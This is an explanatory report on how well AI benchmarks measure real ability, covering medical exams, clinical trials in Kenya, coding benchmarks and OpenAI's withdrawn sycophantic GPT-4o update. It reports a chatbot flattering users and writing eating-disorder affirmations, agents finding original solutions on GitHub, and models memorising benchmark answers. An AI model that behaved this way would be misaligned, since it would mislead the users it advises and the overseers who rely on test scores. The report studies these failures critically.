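A test can be too narrow to support the claims people base on it. MedQA measures whether a model can choose the best of four answers about a fully described case. But heise reports that chatbots' success on medical tests has encouraged health authorities to consider them as a first point of contact for patients. Viz.ai's test of its stroke alert was also narrow, but so was the company's official claim. A general chatbot, by contrast, will answer almost any medical question, regardless of what its developer has tested.

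Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made the general version of this argument in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, before ChatGPT existed. They examined two influential benchmarks: ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English text tasks. Researchers had treated high scores on them as progress towards general vision and general language understanding.

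Raji and colleagues start from the fact that someone selected the particular items in every dataset, often for practical reasons. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for ideas and narrowed down the 30 proposals they received largely by considerations such as licensing and file formats. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and only about 1% from China. A high score therefore shows that a model can do those particular tasks. It would show that the model understands language or images in general only if the tasks represented the whole ability, and Raji and colleagues argue that no fixed dataset can do that.

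The broad interpretation is useful in marketing. In 2021 Microsoft said that one of its models had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

The paper's title comes from a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Raji and colleagues want benchmarks for specific, clearly described tasks, and other methods for studying broad abilities, such as analysing a model's errors or deliberately trying to make it fail. They don't think adding questions to a broad benchmark, like adding rooms to the museum, would solve the problem.

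Exam scores still have some value. The models that did well on MedQA also named a relevant condition in nearly all of the Oxford scenarios, so the exam was reasonable evidence that they could diagnose a written case. But it was poor evidence that they could help a member of the public reach the same diagnosis.

#### A review of 445 benchmarks

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well language model benchmarks establish it. Andrew Bean and Adam Mahdi worked on both this review and the Oxford study.

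The reviewers began with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then helped to screen out irrelevant ones. Finally, 29 experts selected 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a set of questions about each. They found weaknesses in almost all of them:

- **Definitions:** 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness".
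- **Choice of questions:** 12.3% took their material only from whatever was readily available, and another 27.0% did so in part. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- **Scoring:** 81.3% relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer.
- **Statistics:** only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- **Justification:** 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

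The reviewers recommend that developers define the ability they want to test, avoid measuring unrelated skills, choose representative questions, explain the limits of reused data, and check whether models have already seen the questions. They also recommend that developers compare results statistically, analyse errors, and justify the link between the test and the ability.

MedQA reuses exam questions that were free online, so a model may have read them during training and remember some of the answers. The reviewers describe the same flaw in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Models did much worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because they had seen the originals.

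The review has limits too. One expert did the main assessment of most papers, and when two assessed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. A benchmark whose creators don't justify it may still be a good test. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences, including some of those that developers now use most.

### Scoring conversations with HealthBench

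HealthBench, the benchmark OpenAI used for ChatGPT Health, is an attempt to test something closer to real use. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations and was developed with 262 doctors who had practised across 60 countries. An AI grader applies the doctors' criteria to each reply, which can earn credit for asking a useful question, something a multiple-choice exam doesn't allow.

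This broader task exposed weaknesses that an exam would not detect. The leading models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case scores were about a third lower than their average. They were also unreliable at recognising emergencies and asking for missing information. These results are from 2025, and newer models may have improved.

HealthBench could therefore detect part of the gallstones failure, because it tests whether a model asks for more detail. But it scores only the reply, so it would miss the second drop in the Oxford study. A longer reply might meet more of the doctors' criteria while making it harder for a worried person to find the important point.

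### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Researchers have tested a language model during real visits at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Clinicians used the model, so these studies don't show how patients would manage with it on their own.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background while the clinical officer types notes. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem and a yellow bell if it has advice the clinician may want to read. For a serious concern it shows a red alert, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home.

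#### Fewer errors in the records

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, reviewed the records of 5,666 visits.

In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

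The doctors on the panel saw only the written records. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of these clinicians' visits may have looked better because they recorded more. The largest improvement was in history-taking, which fits this explanation. The panel's doctors also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, selected the panel and took part in the analysis. Still, the panel found fewer inappropriate prescriptions in the group with the tool, and longer notes can't easily explain that, so some of the improvement is probably real.

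The benefit depended heavily on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians, showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved, and recognised those who used the tool well. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%.

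An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during that first month. AI Consult had generated several red alerts, including a recommendation to give oxygen, which would have earned credit on a benchmark, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which its first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while the share in the other group stayed roughly level. This is the opposite of the deskilling that researchers fear in colonoscopy, but the clinicians still had the tool, so the result doesn't show how well they would work without it.

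#### Little measurable change for patients

Patients in the AI group did not clearly recover better. In a follow-up call about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

Korom and colleagues also found that patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%). Some patients may have wanted a drug they didn't need, such as an antibiotic, and gone elsewhere when they didn't get it. Counting return visits or visits to other clinics as failures could therefore penalise good care.

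A newer trial used patients' health as its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The trial was published on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

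Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

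The records improved, as in the earlier study. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the clinician had used the tool. But antibiotic use for patients with a fever did not clearly improve, and neither did the diagnosis of high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition.

Clinicians often didn't take the advice, which may be part of the explanation. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. A difference in recovery is also hard to detect because most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does.

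Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm that they could attribute to the tool, but they warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. There were six deaths and 27 hospital admissions. Detecting a modest difference in events this rare would require more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

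## Coding benchmarks: passing tests and writing code a maintainer accepts

Coding looks easier to test than medical advice because a computer can run the code an AI model writes and check the result. AI companies widely used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of this kind, to show how well their models could program. But software maintainers who reviewed AI-written changes that had passed its tests would have rejected about half of them. The tests also failed some code that worked.

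### How SWE-bench Verified works

Open-source software projects publish their code on sites such as GitHub, where anyone can report a bug or propose a change. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the official code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem in the benchmark starts from a resolved bug report or request in one of 12 Python projects.

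1. The model receives the text of the report and the project's code as it was before the fix.
2. It writes a change to the code without seeing the tests.
3. A program applies the change and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The other set passes on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the change hasn't broken unrelated features.
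4. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

One problem comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its username check accepted names that ended with a line break. The fix was a small correction to the pattern that usernames must match. A test can submit such a name and check that Django rejects it.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, had 2,294 problems (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Many were unfair or unclear, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per problem. OpenAI released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

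The tests measure what the code does in the situations someone thought to check, not whether another programmer could understand it or whether it duplicates code the project already has. They miss a security hole unless a test happens to cover it. The second set of tests detects some side effects elsewhere in the project, but only where tests exist.

### What reviewers thought of code that passed

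METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human review. *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge.

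All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, and one didn't do its main job correctly. The agent's unfinished work was still useful, since METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair each change, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on an average task.

Four changes are too few to generalise from, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. METR (2026) improved on both by recruiting four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. They weren't told who had written each change.

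The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. Since the projects had already merged all of these changes, some rejections must reflect differences in judgement or changed standards. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests.

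Maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's conventions, but rejected others because they broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing code didn't do its main job. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

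The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the rejection rate may be quite different for models from late 2026. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. On the other hand, it told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one.

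METR concludes only that a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified can't necessarily resolve 60% of real bug reports without help. It suggests that this gap between benchmark scores and real work may partly explain why experienced open-source developers in an early-2025 study worked more slowly with AI tools, even though the best models could already solve 40–52% of the benchmark's problems.

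### Correct code that fails, and answers learned in training

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers stop too. It had audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems.

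The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for one problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description doesn't mention. A model could fix the bug and still fail because it gave the function another name.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One change to SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs, but the benchmark described only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. Both flaws arise because a developer wrote the tests to check one specific change, and the benchmark used them to judge every solution.

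The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model could not pass any of them fairly, its highest fair score would be about 84%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, which left little room to measure real improvement.

METR found far fewer correct changes that failed the tests than OpenAI did. Its maintainers examined 31 failed changes covering 27 problems and would have accepted a failed change for only one problem. But METR counted more strictly than OpenAI, because the maintainer had to be willing to merge the change, and code can work correctly without meeting a project's standards. METR's sample is also small, so a 95% confidence interval calculated from its count extends to about 19% of problems.

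OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the answers. The projects are public, and many AI companies train on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django may have added this setting in a later version.

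OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether three other models had memorized each problem, prompting them for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced specific details of some problems or their fixes. Given only the identification number of the Django username problem, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the corrected pattern.

OpenAI did not estimate how much this exposure raised any model's score. But it makes the unfair tests more damaging, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that a capable model without that knowledge would fail. The benchmark could therefore understate one model's ability and overstate another's on the same problem.

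OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less evidence of memorised answers. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

### FrontierCode and the maintainer's standards

Cognition, which sells the AI coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether a change is good enough to merge. For the first version, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so the model has to work out more of what the maintainer wants.

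The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are blockers, problems that would stop a maintainer from merging the change, and others cover less serious matters such as style. Software then applies the criteria in several ways:

- It runs tests on the model's code. For some open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to details such as function names, which should prevent the kind of mistake found in the pylint problem.
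- It runs the model's own tests on the old, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on faulty code can't detect the fault.
- It checks whether the model changed files or code that it had no reason to touch.
- A language model judges qualities such as readability against the maintainer's written criteria.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings of several lines, it used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly. The user would see the right text, so an ordinary test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of these warnings would go to the new place.

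Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, keeps most of this method but uses larger tasks, including security fixes, from more projects. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the model should fix both.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November. A change scores zero if it fails any blocker and otherwise gets a weighted share of the points. Passing changes can still lose points for minor faults, so the share of changes that pass every blocker is at least as high as the score and could be well above it. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of changes that maintainers would merge.

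Maintainers don't read each submission, so the result also depends on how well their written criteria, and the language model that applies some of them, reproduce their judgement. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which stops models from learning the answers in training but also makes this hard for outsiders to check. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by the benchmark-tracking research group Epoch AI, labels the benchmark's previous version "Not enough info". OpenAI could identify the faults in SWE-bench Verified only because it had access to the problems and tests.

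Cognition also has a commercial interest in the field it measures. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) describes how Cognition tests Claude models inside Devin, so Cognition is a customer of one of the companies it ranks. There is no evidence that this affected the scores, but it is a reason to want an outside audit.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work, including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who agreed to share past jobs. Each has the client's brief, any files needed for the work, and the finished product. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

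Human graders compare the AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. The same could happen with FrontierCode's criteria, although it is probably easier to define an acceptable code change than a good design.

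In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. About a year later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model, along with results for three others.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 17.9% |

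Opus 5.5 scores less than four points below Fable 5.2 on coding but completes about half as many freelance projects. A buyer who compared only their coding scores would miss most of the difference between them.

### How scores affect products and training

Companies routinely present new models with benchmark scores. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calls SWE-bench one of the benchmarks that "the labs love to list in their model releases". When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, The Decoder reported that the model scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode. By November, FrontierCode 2.0 was the first result in Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2, which it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

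Fable 5's two scores come from tasks that differ in difficulty as well as in grading, so the gap between them doesn't show how much of its passing code a maintainer would reject. The choice of tasks alone can change a score a lot. Lu and colleagues report that the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. A company can therefore make the same model look much better or worse by choosing which result to put first.

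Automatic tests also matter in reinforcement learning, where a program can reward a model whenever its code passes. METR expects this to favour working code over qualities such as clear documentation. It also warns that pursuing higher test scores could encourage reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task as intended. Some agents in METR's 2025 study found the original developer's solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those attempts. Using language models to grade code quality might let the reward cover more than passing tests, but METR considered it an open question how well this would work.

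Inaccurate scores can also affect safety decisions. OpenAI uses coding evaluations in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking potentially dangerous abilities in its models. For this purpose, a test that understates a model's ability could be more dangerous than one that overstates it.

Automatic tests remain attractive despite their known faults because they are quick, reusable and cheap to run. Maintainers spent more than 6,000 hours on the 150 tasks in the first FrontierCode before any model attempted them, and the Remote Labor Index needs people to judge each new set of results. An old benchmark also allows comparisons with earlier models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed", but Epoch AI still runs 484 of its 500 problems.

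This looks more like convenience than deliberate avoidance, since OpenAI paid for the audit and published the results. METR says automatic benchmarks still help to compare models, provided that people treat them as one piece of evidence among several.

### What happens to the code after it is merged

These benchmarks and reviews all end once the finished work is judged, so none of them tracks whether other programmers can maintain the code in the following months. FrontierCode's criteria for readability and good design are predictions about future upkeep, based on maintainers' experience. METR's estimate of 26 minutes of repairs comes closest to measuring upkeep, but it covers work needed before merging.

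Mazeika and colleagues excluded some work from the Remote Labor Index because it was hard to grade. They left out projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results, and projects that require interaction with other people. They also left out back-end development, the programming of the parts of a website or app that users don't see, because graders could not easily evaluate it on their web platform. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can keep a company's systems running.

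A maintainer's approval is not enough to show that AI-written code is secure, because even experienced maintainers can miss security flaws in their own projects. While Cognition was checking its tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, an AI agent found a vulnerability in a project's own version of a change. Cognition's staff confirmed the vulnerability and reported it to the maintainers.

To measure these harms, researchers could follow AI-written and human-written changes of similar size after projects merge them, and count later repairs, reversals and security reports. The models in METR's maintainer study were already about six months old or more when it appeared, and a year of follow-up would make that delay much longer. The standard for good code could also change by then. METR raises the possibility that documentation and readability will matter less if AI agents do most of the maintenance, though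 it considers this somewhat unlikely because those qualities tend to help as projects grow.

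## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: flattery the release tests did not measure

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. By 29 April it had withdrawn the update because the chatbot had become sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or praised people when the facts didn't justify it. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways and the results looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy.

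### What changed in training

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback from users. It gave a fuller explanation three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. Several reward signals rate whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

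Adding a reward signal makes the others count for less. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user approval carries 10% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 7.6 to 6.3. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.4. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights. The company did say it believed that its changes together had weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

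The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results showing how much each change contributed, so the thumbs-up signal is a likely but unproven cause.

### Release and withdrawal

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation) to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

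OpenAI said that, besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder. The story spread quickly, and by 30 April several journalists had contacted Willison (2025) about it.

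### What the release checks measured

OpenAI used four kinds of check before releasing an update. One was a set of automated evaluations, which tested the model on stored questions about mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be to its users. The April update's scores generally looked good, including those for behaviour.

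Experts inside OpenAI also spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". None explicitly reported sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI's safety tests, which could block a release, focused on direct harm by malicious users but also covered the model's answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI gave no separate results from these tests for this update. A test built around malicious users would tend to miss sycophancy, which can harm someone who sincerely wants advice. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests mostly to track progress, not to block a release.

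The last check was an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies they preferred, and how much they used the product. These users seemed to like the new version.

This trial was a poor check on the new training because both relied on users' approval. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings in the trial could simply mean that the model had learned to earn them. Passi and Barocas described a similar problem with credit scores, where a flaw shared by the training and test labels doesn't show up in the test results.

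OpenAI then had to weigh a few testers' impressions against good scores and satisfied users. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". No test had failed, and OpenAI had no way to measure the behavior that testers had found "slightly off". It also expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance.

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying related problems, including emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI said that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus at the time. There is no evidence that the company left out a sycophancy test to hide a problem.

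### How often models side with users

The largest controlled study of the problem, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on 11,587 prompts. A language model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The researchers left out replies that took no clear position.

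One set of 2,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models still endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about deception, illegality and other harmful conduct.

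The Decoder describes a post from someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's "intention to clean up" and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

The study's headline figure is that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. That rate was zero because of how the researchers selected the posts. They report similar results using judgements from paid online workers instead.

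Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophancy affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the difference sycophancy made, on a scale from 1 to 7.

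| | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use, but were still statistically significant. Making the reply warmer or colder, or telling people that a human had written it, did not significantly change the effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those in the non-sycophantic groups apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic groups.

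These experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. They also measured people's stated intentions shortly after one conversation, not whether they later repaired the relationship.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares an ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic one with a control group. The ordinary chatbot moderated people's initial leanings, while the sycophantic one had no significant effect on them. In that setting, people who used the sycophantic chatbot missed a useful challenge to their leanings but did not become more extreme.

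### Whether users reward flattery

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies distorted participants' judgement, yet participants rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot. A company that trains its model on ratings, or judges an update by how much people use it, could therefore make the model more sycophantic without intending to. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as a model learning to exploit quirks in its evaluators instead of giving better answers.

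Developers also have a commercial incentive to allow flattery, because people will use a chatbot more if they enjoy it. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce a behaviour that encourages adoption. But the April episode shows that flattery can embarrass a company if it becomes obvious.

Later studies suggest that users don't always prefer more flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people used an objective assistant, an ordinary one or one of two sycophantic versions. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 for the objective assistant and 4.41 for the ordinary one, and people trusted the objective one less. Ratings of the ordinary and sycophantic assistants did not differ significantly.

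This result points to a different weakness in user ratings. They may discourage a company from making its chatbot more objective, and they may not show when an update makes it more sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found something similar among novices solving problems with two chatbots, one of them sycophantic. Most couldn't tell the two apart, and they rated both highly for helpfulness and reliability.

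People may notice praise more readily than agreement. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who found a chatbot obsequious trusted it less, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34. Trust was almost unrelated to how uncritically the chatbot agreed with them. Users might therefore complain when a chatbot calls them a genius but not when it accepts their one-sided account of an argument.

Some people also value the support. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses posts by ChatGPT users. Some described the chatbot as an accessible source of therapeutic help, while others worried that constant validation encouraged people to cut off friends and relatives. Test designers therefore can't count every kind or encouraging reply as a failure. They have to judge whether the encouragement is warranted, which is harder than counting compliments.

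### What OpenAI added to its tests

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, or with its personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was proxy measurements or testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. For some updates, it planned to invite volunteers to try the model and give feedback before release.

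Tests for users in distress took longer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It updated the model on 3 October 2025 and, on 27 October, published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which announced that standard safety tests for future models would cover emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies as well as suicide and self-harm, which were already covered.

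OpenAI also estimated what share of its users showed signs of these problems in a given week. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users reported in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025). The last two columns show how often the earlier and updated GPT-5 models gave acceptable replies in OpenAI's automated tests.

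| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

A problem that affects fewer than two users in a thousand can therefore involve more than a million people each week. The three rows overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. They also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because some users were already unwell.

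The estimates are uncertain because the signs are rare. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 unaffected users, it would produce about 800,000 false cases a week. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty and said its figures could change substantially as its methods improved.

A small trial of an update can also miss harm that affects few users. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if the update harmed all seven, their ratings would hardly affect the average. OpenAI's new tests deal with this by using more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each problem.

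GPT-5's score of 27% shows a serious weakness in a model that OpenAI released after the April episode. However, the test conversations are deliberately harder than usual, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-5 mishandled most such conversations in practice. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI wrote the standards for the tests, which, like HealthBench, score only the chatbot's replies.

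### The lawsuits

Families and users have sued OpenAI over deaths and psychological harm, but most of their claims are about GPT-4o in general, not only the update that OpenAI withdrew. Five of the eight original California cases concern deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, filed the first of the eight on 26 August 2025, and lawyers filed the other seven on 6 November.

In their memorandum, attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the plaintiffs say that all eight cases concern alleged harm connected with GPT-4o that arose in or after April 2025. They allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and designed it to create psychological dependence. They list sycophancy among its harmful features, along with memory of intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy and constant availability.

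The withdrawn update was in use for only about five days. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and went back to an earlier version of it after withdrawing the update. The April update therefore can't explain harm from conversations that took place entirely before or after those five days. Linking it to a particular case would require checking the dates of the conversations and which version of the model the person used.

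On 3 February 2026 a judge ordered the eight cases and four later ones to proceed together. In August another judge approved the leadership of the plaintiffs' legal team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Both decisions concern how the court will manage the cases, and neither is a finding that ChatGPT caused anyone's death or illness.

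In a related federal case, the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself claims that ChatGPT drove him to do it. In April 2026, in another procedural ruling, a judge allowed the suit to continue alongside a state case brought by the mother's estate (Law360, *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, 2025).

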